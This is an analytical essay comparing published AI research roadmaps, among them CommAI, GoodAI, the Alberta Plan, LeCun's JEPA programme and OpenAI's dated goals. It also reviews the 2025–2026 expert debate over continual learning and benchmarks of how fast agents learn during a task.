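Even a plan that allows for unexpected routes and general methods may aim at the wrong goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI is a poor guiding goal for the field. It describes six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals and says that talk of AGI makes each one worse. The last column below applies the traps to roadmaps and is inferred from the paper's definitions.

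| Trap | What goes wrong | How it could appear on a roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared term hides disagreement about goals | Two teams both list "planning" but want to build different systems |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute | An author marks an obstacle as overcome without a test |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Choices about values pass as technical ones | A score gives ten abilities equal weight as if that were a measurement |
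| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide the goal | A team works on whatever a popular benchmark rewards |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions | The goal is "as many tasks as possible", with no list of tasks |
| Normalised exclusion | Affected people and other disciplines have no say | Nobody asks bookkeepers what the bookkeeping agent should do |

Goel avoids the first trap by dropping the term "AGI", but he does not avoid generality debt. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it handles and its success on data it has never seen. An obstacle to one kind may not matter for another.

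They recommend more specific goals, a range of goals and approaches, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the people AI affects. They argue partly that a field can neglect a good idea for decades. Deep learning was out of favour while industry invested in expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists. If most funding follows a single map, an error in that map could cause similar neglect.

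Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether researchers should define AGI better rather than give it up. They admit that they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the traps, but they think the term has acquired a cultural meaning that careful definitions will not remove. They also think people usually adopt it because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. If the field wants an overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting people.

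Their examples show that these problems occur in AI research. But they include no comparison between projects that aim at AGI and similar projects with other goals, so it is uncertain how much the goal itself contributes to the problems. Benchmark-chasing, for example, could continue under almost any goal with a public leaderboard.

Their objection applies mainly to a single plan for the whole field, and to any map whose end goal is too vague to test. A map for the bookkeeping agent would meet their demand for a specific goal, particularly if bookkeepers and their clients helped define that goal. Several groups could also keep maps for different goals and compare them, which would preserve the variety that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want.

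The selection procedure also involves a choice of values, because it counts every month saved as a benefit. A group that thinks society needs more time to prepare for general agents might count the same month as a harm. It could use the same map and estimates but choose to work on better tests instead of better memory.

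## Research programmes that worked from a published roadmap

A result that matches an entry in a research group's earlier roadmap does not necessarily show that the roadmap influenced the work. The group may have begun the work before writing the roadmap, or might have done it anyway. Dates help to settle this, as does evidence that someone chose a project because of the roadmap. Programmes that have worked from published roadmaps differ a lot in both respects.

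### Teaching a machine by conversation

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, all working at Facebook's AI research laboratory, set out to build a machine that learns new concepts through communication about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge. They thought existing methods failed at this because those methods couldn't store learned skills in long-term memory and combine them later.

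To make researchers face this obstacle, they designed a simulated world with three parts. The Learner is the system in training. The Teacher, a simple scripted program, sets tasks and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The Environment is a grid with barriers and objects such as apples, but it exists only as text. The Learner receives and sends this text as a stream of bits, so it has to learn even the letters.

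The lessons build on each other:

1. The Learner repeats characters, then words, then commands such as "I move".
2. It gets a reward only if a command has the intended effect, so walking into a wall earns nothing.
3. It turns an order such as "find an apple" into a series of moves.
4. It asks the Teacher for directions when searching at random would take too long.

Later levels require skills from earlier ones. Within a level, the tasks have no fixed order, because it is hard to predict which tasks every kind of learner will find difficult. A Learner's score is the number of new tasks it completes in a fixed time, counted from its first attempt. This penalises systems that need huge numbers of examples to memorise a pattern.

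Mikolov and colleagues described the training and scoring in detail but had no concrete proposal for building the Learner. They also admitted that working in an artificial world might lead researchers to overrate some problems and neglect others that are more common in real settings.

Two years later, *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) presented a public software platform based on these ideas, along with a simpler set of tasks. In the early tasks, the learner gets a rule and a string of letters and must say whether the string follows the rule. For instance, "ABAB" follows the rule "AB or CD". Later tasks add "and" and "not", or ask the learner to write a string of its own. A learner that reuses its skills should need less and less practice. Baroni and colleagues conjectured that existing methods would need an astronomical number of examples to solve even these tasks.

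### GoodAI's list of skills

The game developer Marek Rosa started GoodAI, a company in Prague, in 2014 with $10 million of his own money. The company released its first roadmap in November 2016. *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review* (Rosa, 2016) described the roadmap as an ordered list of the skills an AI would need to reach human-level intelligence. Each skill was an open research problem that GoodAI could give to its own staff, other researchers or hobbyists.

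The roadmap's order reflected the idea that an agent can learn a hard task more easily if it first learns simpler skills that it can reuse. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) gives the example of a newborn who has to get to the airport. She has almost no chance of discovering how by trial and error, but if she first learns to crawl and then to walk, she can use those skills on the way.

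*Consolidating the Search for General AI*, a paper by Rosa and Feyereisl for a December 2016 workshop, explains how they derived research problems from the list. They defined tasks the agent should be able to complete and turned its failures into research problems. A team could solve a problem by changing the agent's design or its curriculum, the series of lessons it learns from. The lists were only partly ordered, so some skills could develop side by side, but each solution was supposed to build on earlier ones. By this standard, even chess remained an unsolved problem, because existing chess programs had not learned the game by reusing simpler skills.

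GoodAI also founded the AI Roadmap Institute in December 2016. The institute was meant to translate different groups' roadmaps into common terms, so readers could see where the roadmaps agreed or differed and which problems nobody was working on. This would have addressed the differences in vocabulary that Cremer later found in her interviews.

Rosa and Feyereisl compared GoodAI's own training environment with Facebook's. Both used lessons of increasing difficulty, but GoodAI's agent operated in a visual world, while Facebook's had only text. Rosa and Feyereisl considered the two complementary because nobody knew how much visual input a system needs to understand language. They suspected that a text-only approach would make it harder to tell which tasks were difficult.

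The comparison identifies a real disagreement between two roadmaps, and it is short enough to be useful. However, there is little sign that the institute produced many more comparisons. GoodAI's *Events* lists events only from December 2016 to May 2017, and the last is a workshop on the danger of a race to build general AI. Two of the three publications in GoodAI's *Proposals* are also about that race.

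### The General AI Challenge

In February 2017 GoodAI opened the General AI Challenge, for which Rosa (2017) announced $5 million in prize money over several years. Mikolov joined the jury. The first round was about gradual learning, the use of old skills to learn new ones faster. The challenge is an unusually clear case of roadmaps leading to work by outsiders, since the problem came from GoodAI's own roadmap and GoodAI based the tasks on Facebook's simpler set.

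Over 500 people from 56 countries registered for the round, according to *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017), but GoodAI received only 13 submissions. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports that eight of these included a working agent. GoodAI tested the agents on a secret curriculum similar to the public one. No agent finished it, and the best completed nearly 25% of the tasks. The jury named no winner and divided a $7,000 prize among four finalists.

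The result agrees with the conjecture of Baroni and colleagues but supports it only weakly. One finalist heard of the competition two months before the deadline and spent almost 150 hours of his spare time on his entry. A well-funded laboratory might have done much better with the same methods.

The test itself may also have caused some of the failures. GoodAI found that the interface had created unnecessary technical difficulties and that the test had moved on from some early tasks sooner than participants wanted. Some agents used all 24 hours of their computing time on the first task, so their results don't measure their ability on the later ones.

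GoodAI planned to repeat the round in 2018, but it used the Challenge's second round, from January to May of that year, to collect proposals for avoiding an AI race. Its *Round results* lists no later round.

### GoodAI changes its map

GoodAI (2021) published a new research roadmap with four areas in place of the ordered skills:

- learning to learn
- lifelong learning, which includes the gradual learning of the earlier map
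- open-endedness, or an agent's ability to keep inventing goals for itself
- generalisation to problems unlike those in training.

The company had meanwhile settled on a design that *BADGER* (Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2019) had introduced. A Badger agent consists of many modules that send each other messages. The modules follow the same rules of behaviour, but each has its own internal state. Training has two loops. In the outer loop, developers search for rules that make the modules good at learning together. In the inner loop, the agent uses those rules to learn during its lifetime.

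In its new roadmap, GoodAI objected to any fixed curriculum, including the one it had planned in 2016, because the learner eventually runs out of tasks, or of tasks hard enough to teach it anything. GoodAI therefore wanted environments that keep producing new problems. It pursued six variants of the design at once and warned readers that the plan might change.

The document gives few measurements, and none of how close any variant came to lifelong learning. GoodAI reports that one variant learned a way of training other networks that transferred significantly better to new tasks. In another, computation grew with the square of the number of modules, so large agents would need a great deal of it.

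GoodAI gave grants to outside researchers, including university researchers in several countries, to work on its four areas. Mikolov received one to find a simpler form of novelty search, and another went to Kai Arulkumaran, who later helped repeat the Picbreeder experiment with AI models in place of people. The recipients already worked on related questions, so the grants probably influenced their choice of project more than the roadmap did.

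### Language models arrive by another route

Mikolov and colleagues hoped to build a machine that would take instructions in ordinary language, write computer programs, look things up on the internet by writing commands, and help scientists find promising research. In one scene they describe, a son asks it to make sure his elderly mother gets an hour of exercise a day, and it suggests that she walk to a shop at a suitable distance. Agents built on language models can now do much of this.

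Developers of language models worked in almost the reverse order of the Facebook roadmap, in which the Learner masters a toy world first and reads large amounts of text later. They began with the text, and then taught the models to follow instructions and use tools. Mikolov and colleagues also preferred a network that grows as it learns, and doubted that a very large network of fixed size, the kind used in today's language models, would develop a useful structure.

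This case is strong evidence that research can go better without a roadmap. People who improved translation and text prediction step by step came much closer to the goal than the entrants who worked on the prescribed lessons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because language models received vastly more money and computing power. But nothing in the roadmap gave funders reason to expect text prediction to be a good investment.

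The obstacle has stayed relevant longer than the roadmap's proposed route to overcoming it. Most language models still depend on outside files for long-term memory. GoodAI returned to the problem in 2023, when it released Charlie Mnemonic, an assistant that added long-term memory to OpenAI's GPT-4. Rosa now writes that he works on games and autonomous agents, including drone swarms and characters in those games.

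### The Alberta Plan

In August 2022, Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski of the University of Alberta published *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, intended to cover the next five to ten years. The plan's agent learns from ordinary experience throughout its life, with no separate training period, in a world far more complex than itself. Nearly all the steps concern general methods of learning and planning, in line with Sutton's bitter lesson.

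| Step | What the researchers want to achieve |
|---|---|
| 1 | Continual learning from labelled examples, with given features |
| 2 | Continual discovery of new features |
| 3–4 | Continual prediction, then continual control of actions |
| 5–6 | Prediction and control when the aim is a high average reward over an endless life |
| 7 | Planning for average reward |
| 8 | A first complete agent, which learns a model of the world and plans with it one step at a time |
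| 9 | Better choice of what to think about and what to explore |
| 10 | An agent that sets itself subtasks, learns skills for them and plans with those skills |
| 11 | An agent, called Oak, that also judges which features, subtasks and skills are worth keeping |
| 12 | An agent that increases the abilities of another agent, such as a person |

Sutton and his colleagues wrote that the steps were in a natural order but that they would often depart from it. They said that useful research could begin at any step, and that they had already made progress on complete agents, which come last.

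The best-known result concerns the first two steps. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, showed that standard neural networks gradually lose their ability to learn. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of picture, then two others, and so on for thousands of tasks. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, according to a 2023 preprint of the work. By then, the deep network did about as well as a linear one, which can't learn features.

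In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on five classes of picture and kept adding five more until it had 100. The earlier training helped at first, but by the end the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100 classes.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, so that the network always has some fresh units to learn with. In these experiments, it kept networks able to learn. The picture tasks did not test whether a network remembered the early tasks, so the results show progress against loss of plasticity but not against forgetting.

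The plan did little to start this work. Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood had described continual backpropagation in a preprint in August 2021, a year before the plan came out, and Lyle, Rowland and Dabney reported a similar loss in reinforcement learning in the spring of 2022. The plan made the problem part of a larger programme.

Later work fits other steps of the plan. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) trained agents that learn from each experience once, as it arrives, without storing it. This is close to the condition the plan sets for its agent. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average reward from each reward the agent received, which made learning easier when distant consequences mattered. Both papers came from researchers with ties to the Alberta group, so they are better evidence of a consistent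 programme than of the plan's influence on outsiders.

In August 2025 Sutton gave a talk outlining the agent of step 11, by then written OaK, and pointed to the separate pieces of work that contribute to it. Meinert and colleagues describe the same situation in their 2026 paper, whose title calls continual reinforcement learning an integration problem. Four years into the plan, the researchers had measurable results for several of the early steps, but the complete agent was still largely a design.

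### LeCun's modules

Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, when he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in June 2022. His map is a design with six modules:

- perception, which estimates the present state of the world
- a world model, which predicts what would happen after a possible action
- a cost module, which scores the predicted outcomes
- an actor, which looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost
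- short-term memory, which keeps track of states and their costs
- a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to the task.

LeCun thought the world model was the hardest part and proposed a way to train it, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The method hides part of a picture or video and trains a network to predict a summary of the hidden part from the rest. Because it predicts only a summary, the network doesn't have to guess details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. But training can go wrong if the network gives every input the same summary, because its predictions are then always right but tell us nothing about the input. Much of the technical work has gone into preventing this.

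LeCun's colleagues at Meta built a series of such models.

| Model | Training material | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA (2023) | Pictures | Good picture recognition after less than 72 hours of training on 16 processors |
| V-JEPA (2024) | 2 million videos | 72.2% on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising actions with objects |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | Over a million hours of video | 77.3% on the same test |
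| V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) | V-JEPA 2, plus less than 62 hours of robot video | Robot arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts |

The robot result matters most for general agents because it combines perception, prediction and action. The robot arms were in laboratories that the model had not seen in training. The system predicted a summary of the result of each of many possible movements. It then chose the movement whose summary was closest to that of a goal picture.

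But people did part of the planning. For picking up and placing an object, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and they fixed how long the robot should pursue each one. LeCun's paper calls for an agent that breaks a long task into stages by itself. The cost module only measured the distance to a picture, and the system had nothing like a configurator. So these experiments seriously tested only two of the six modules.

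LeCun's roadmap deserves more credit for the work that followed it than the Alberta Plan does for the discovery of plasticity loss. The first model appeared about seven months after LeCun's paper and used the method and name the paper had proposed. Still, LeCun and others had trained networks to match representations of images before 2022, and he had enough influence at Meta to start such projects without a published roadmap.

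LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. In March 2026 the company announced it had raised about $1.03 billion. Its managers said they planned a long period of basic research rather than an early product, so the funding is evidence of investors' confidence, not technical success. The same month, LeCun and academic colleagues presented LeWorldModel, a small JEPA with about 15 million weights that learns directly from images on a single graphics processor. It made training simpler and planning much faster on a set of simulated control tasks. This work improves the world model but doesn't yet show that the whole design works.

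### The American community roadmap of 2019

A roadmap can also be written to influence a government's budget. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (CRA, 2019) came from the Computing Community Consortium, part of the Computing Research Association (CRA), and from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the work. The organisers presented it at AAAI's conference in January 2019, while still writing it, and asked the researchers there for comments (Drobnis, 2019, *AI Roadmap is Presented to the Community at the AAAI Conference*).

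The technical chapters of CRA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* grew out of workshops on subjects such as integrated intelligence and meaningful interaction between people and machines. But the roadmap puts the most emphasis on institutional limits in infrastructure, education and the workforce, and proposes a national AI infrastructure and training programmes to remove them.

CRA argued for spending by citing other countries' commitments. Germany had allocated €3 billion to AI and France €1.5 billion. Britain had pledged £1 billion, with money for 1,000 doctoral students and 8,000 specialised teachers. China had announced at least four centres at $50 million a year each and a national laboratory at $1 billion a year.

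Some American funding later resembled the report's proposals, but this does not show that anyone made a budget decision because of the roadmap. In October 2019, two months after the report, the National Science Foundation announced a programme of national AI research institutes, and it named the first seven in August 2020. An agency needs more than two months to prepare a large programme, so the institutes were probably in preparation before the report appeared. A government pilot to give researchers shared computing power and data began in January 2024. The researchers who wrote the report also advised agencies in other ways, and competition with China was a reason to spend more regardless of the report.

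A group that wanted to show such an effect could compare its recommendations with the wording of later funding calls, or ask the officials who wrote those calls. It would also have to count the recommendations that nobody funded.

### OpenAI's dated goals

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet them. His announcement did not list the obstacles to these goals or give a test for deciding when OpenAI had reached them.

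On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. In the terms that Field and colleagues drew from their interviews, such a system handles parts of a project while people direct the project as a whole.

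Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed less than half of these successful tasks alone, and their share of all attempted tasks must have been lower still. A continuing need for help is compatible with the word "intern", but it makes the milestone less informative, because an agent that needs one short correction in eight hours would be counted the same way as one that needs a new plan every hour.

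Naam's estimate for OpenAI's agents is far shorter, at 16 minutes, but it does not contradict the milestone because it requires 80% success, a much stricter standard of reliability. The difference shows how much such estimates depend on whether a person is there to catch mistakes.

To meet its March 2028 goal, OpenAI would have to remove most of this help and let the system choose some of its own questions. A roadmap would list the separate abilities the system still needs, such as noticing a failed experiment, deciding when to abandon an idea and judging which result is worth pursuing. Without such a list, outsiders can check whether OpenAI claims success on time but can't follow its progress before then.

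It is hard to tell how much the goals affected OpenAI's research. Managers may move people and computing power to a project because it has a public target date. But OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to automate research anyway, and a company that sets its own test can usually define success so that its current system passes.

### Comparing the programmes

| Programme | How specific the map was | Whether its makers revised it | Who outside used it |
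|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's Teacher and Learner | Detailed lessons and scoring, no design for the learner | Simpler tasks in 2017 | GoodAI and the entrants in its competition |
| GoodAI | A partly ordered list of skills, later four research areas and a design | Replaced by 2021 | Competition entrants; recipients of grants |
| Alberta Plan | Twelve steps tied to particular learning methods | The agent of step 11 worked out further by 2025 | Mostly researchers with ties to the group |
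| LeCun | Six modules and a training method for one of them | Training methods changed, while the modules remained the goal | Academic colleagues and investors |
| US community roadmap | Broad research areas and proposals for institutions | Comments invited on the draft | No documented effect on funding |
| OpenAI | Two dates, with a definition of the first goal when OpenAI declared it met | The date for the second goal kept | Commentators who track the dates |

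Outsiders mostly adopted things they could use directly, such as a set of tests, a training method or a grant. There is much less evidence that anyone adopted another group's order of obstacles, perhaps because the order depends on the agent's design. Someone who builds agents from language models has little use for step 5 of the Alberta Plan, but can still measure whether a network loses its ability to learn.

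When GoodAI revised its roadmap, it dropped the fixed curriculum after finding a good argument against it, but it also replaced the skill list with broad areas and six experimental designs, which made success harder to recognise. Under the 2016 roadmap, an agent either completed a task or failed it. The Alberta group has kept the same steps for longer, which makes its progress easier to follow, but a mistake in the overall design could go unnoticed until the researchers try to assemble the complete agent.

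More results can also be traced to the more specific roadmaps. That doesn't prove that being specific makes research more productive, because a vague roadmap could have influenced just as many projects without leaving traceable evidence. Experienced researchers with their own laboratories also wrote the specific roadmaps, and they would probably have published good work on these subjects without one.

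## Roadmaps in expert and public debate

Lists of obstacles also influence people who don't use them to plan research, because they let people debate something more specific than when general AI will arrive. In 2025 and 2026, many of these debates were about continual learning.

### Patel's case for continual learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described the problem in a June 2025 essay. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools for his podcast that would make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips to post and help him write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short, text-only tasks that should suit a language model.

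His main complaint was that the models did not get better with practice. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was gone by the end of the session. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked.

He compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No instructions would be good enough for a beginner to play well at the first attempt. He had a similar problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which summarises long sessions to save space. The agent often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

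Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, AI should automate such work within five years, because companies could easily collect training data for each task. Patel also said he would take an even bet on 2028 for an AI that does a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and on 2032 for one that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

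The essay is good evidence about one person's work with the models of mid-2025, but weaker evidence that continual learning is the bottleneck elsewhere. In a reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) with a little reinforcement learning would solve the podcast problems, and that developers had not yet made this easy to do. He thought something else limited most useful work. In programming, for example, agents failed to match people who had three hours, usually because the agents got confused or acted badly.

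Greenblatt therefore accepted continual learning as an obstacle but doubted that it was usually the bottleneck. Patel could test this for his podcast with a substitution experiment, fine-tuning one model on his editors' corrections and comparing its transcripts with those of a model given only written instructions.

### How hard the experts thought it was

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence agreed with him. Sutskever pointed out that people lack most of the knowledge an AGI is supposed to have and rely on continual learning instead. He imagined a superintelligence as something like an eager 15-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This changes the roadmap's goal from a system that can already do every job to one that can learn every job.

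However, Sutskever thought the more fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, partly because she can tell how well she is doing without a teacher. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a value function, which estimates how well a task is likely to turn out while it is still under way. He expected value functions to make training more efficient but thought developers could get the same results more slowly without them. He later clarified that scaling up current methods would keep improving models but leave "something important" missing (The Decoder, 2025).

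Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted on the No Priors podcast that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026).

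Amodei later made a different argument in a 2026 discussion with Patel. According to the notes in *Ingest*, he argued that continual learning might not be necessary, because models already generalise from their training and can learn from a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the context window. An unnecessary problem would come off the roadmap, whereas an easy one would stay on it with an early date. Amodei may have good evidence that the problem is easy or that it is unnecessary, but his company also has a commercial interest in both claims.

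Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, was less optimistic. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview, Patel asked him why it would take a decade to build agents that could work like an employee or an intern. Karpathy answered that existing agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, couldn't operate a computer properly and had no continual learning. Patel said he had no idea whether continual learning would take 5, 10 or 50 years. Karpathy said his estimate of a decade was an intuition based on about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail.

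Karpathy also gave an example of researchers tackling an obstacle too early. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. Clicking at random almost never earned the agent a reward, so it had little to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which already represent much of what appears on the screen. Karpathy was right that agents needed to use computers, but he thinks the work could not succeed until language models existed.

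Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy thought AGI was at least a decade away. He had been talking about agents that one could hire, but the podcast's title also presented his answer as a claim about AGI. A reader who knows only the date can't tell which problem, if solved sooner, would prove him wrong.

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes a January 2025 interview in which Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing. He also wanted consistent performance across all cognitive tasks and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. He nevertheless expected AGI in three to five years. On a later podcast, he added continual learning and world models to the list. The post describes his forecast as hard to believe because researchers have worked on several of these problems for decades. But researchers now have far more computing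 power and money, so they could still solve these problems quickly.

### What people mean by continual learning

Some of these disagreements are about words. Karpathy compared continual learning to sleep, when the brain seems to turn some of the day's experience into lasting changes. He wanted models to do something similar by reviewing what had happened and training it into their weights, perhaps into a small separate set for each user. Transformer also treats learning as a change in the weights.

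Others care only about whether useful information persists. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes models that read their own notes from earlier conversations. One model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. The post predicts that newer models will use notes better and that such memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues for this approach by analogy with flight. Engineers built aeroplanes with engines and fixed wings without first learning how to fly by flapping, so agents may not need to learn the way brains do.

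A third use concerns improvement during a single long task, which ByteDance's benchmark *EdgeBench* (2026) measures. Patel set the hardest standard in his 2032 bet. After six months, an AI video editor would have to understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

| Meaning | Who uses it | Do systems do it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights change with experience in use | Karpathy, Transformer | Rarely, and usually in specialised products |
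| Information carries over to later sessions | *Prosaic Continual Learning* | Yes, through notes and databases |
| Results improve during one long task | *EdgeBench* | Yes |
| The system learns a job as well as a person does | Patel | Not yet |

Who is right depends on the definition. If saved notes count, Douglas's prediction had arguably come true before he made it. But nothing released by early October 2026 had met the standard of learning like a human employee. Forrester found that year that models still did not adapt to a person's preferences over months.

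Amodei's claim that continual learning may be unnecessary is also more plausible under some definitions of the term than others. An agent with a good enough context window and notes might not need weight updates, but if continual learning means learning on the job, an agent intended to do that needs it by definition. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage also depended on a rule that excluded outside tools.

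Very capable agents may not need to meet the strictest definition, which is learning as much as a person from the same experience and the same computation. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while AI companies would soon use 10²⁷ in a single training run, the equivalent of about 3,300 lifetimes. An AI that met this definition would therefore soon be far more capable than people. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns this efficiently.

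### How fast agents learn from their environments

*EdgeBench* provides the most detailed numbers on learning during a task. ByteDance's researchers collected 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, mathematics and games, which took human experts an average of 57.2 hours each. An agent can test its work freely and submit it to a separate judge, which scores it on hidden cases and sends back feedback. The researchers ran five models on every task three times for 12 hours each time, and some for longer, for a total of roughly 38,000 hours.

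Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far after t hours closely follows

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve has the same form as METR's time-horizon curve, but rises with working time instead of falling with task length.

| Model | Score after 2 hours | Score after 12 hours |
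|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 23.3 | 31.0 |

The researchers call this curve a scaling law, but the close fit is less impressive than it looks. The best score so far can never go down, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps and plateaus in each one. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the researchers' curve. The data still clearly show steady improvement with diminishing returns, since most of the models reached about three quarters of their final score within two hours.

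A longer run also gives an agent more chances to succeed by luck. To check for this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. It worked continuously in one condition and made six two-hour attempts from scratch in the other, where the researchers kept the best attempt. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the best attempts averaged 36.1, so luck alone does not explain the improvement.

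But the continuous runs kept their files as well as the feedback, so part of the 6.9-point difference may come from building on half-finished work rather than from lessons learned. The researchers could separate the two by giving a fresh agent the unfinished files without the history. They did compare context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 tasks, with the same access to files. After 12 hours, agents with the larger window still scored 4.4 points higher, which suggests that files did not fully replace what the agent could keep in context.

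The researchers also measured how much each model improved over two hours, which they call learning speed, on 18 tasks where all the models started out about equally badly, with an average score of about 7. Learning speed rose roughly eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The trend across the leading models is a doubling about every three months.

Similar first scores reduce the effect of earlier knowledge but do not remove it. A newer model may do more with the same feedback because it is better at programming. The share of submissions that beat the previous best also rose, which could reflect better programming or better learning. The difference may not matter to a user, but a roadmap lists programming and learning separately.

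### What would still count as unsolved

None of these experiments tests whether an agent retains what it learns from one run to the next. An agent might get better at a firm's accounts over a day, then begin the next month with only its notes. To measure lasting learning, researchers would have to give the same agent a related task later, compare it with a fresh copy, and retest its old skills for forgetting.

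Some researchers are designing models whose weights change during use. Transformer describes Google's Titans design, in which a small memory module adjusts its own weights when something surprising happens while the main model stays fixed. Google's later Nested Learning uses layers that change at different speeds, so fast ones can take in new information while slow ones preserve what the model already knows. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard designs on several benchmarks.

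HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, though, and its tests did not show whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that the method was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made the model forget a little less. He told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learns without overwriting old memories.

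Richard Sutton is more confident about catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But the image experiments with this method did not test for forgetting, so they do not establish his claim.

Patel also expects copies of a model to combine what they learn in different jobs, which would make continual learning much more powerful than it is in people. Second Thoughts doubts that this would be easy. The networks of an accounting agent and a therapy agent may have changed in incompatible ways, and the accounting agent would know confidential details about its clients. Agents could therefore learn well individually even if no one had worked out how to combine what they learn.

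### How lists change an argument

A list of obstacles can show that two people disagree about less than they thought. An *AI 2027* co-author answered Patel by comparing their forecasts item by item. Both gave AI an even chance of completing long projects on a computer by around 2028. They differed mainly on continual learning, which Patel forecast for 2032 and the co-author for the end of 2028. The co-author expected AI to speed up AI research, so that ideas that might otherwise arrive in 2032 would arrive in 2028. Their disagreement about the date of AGI therefore depended mainly on whether automated research would speed up the invention of learning methods.

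*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* proposes asking forecasters about each missing capability separately. The post's guess is that most people would then give later dates for AGI. They might, but the later dates would not necessarily be more accurate, since forecasters may wrongly treat the obstacles as independent.

Some entries on these lists are also vague. The same post describes a world model as something between a philosophical concept and a technical term, and notes that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably. A reader replied that people could not agree on what AGI was and asked for proper definitions. Second Thoughts suggests that something is missing from current AI but admits it can't say exactly what, and describes "judgement" and "insight" as crude labels that probably cover many different abilities.

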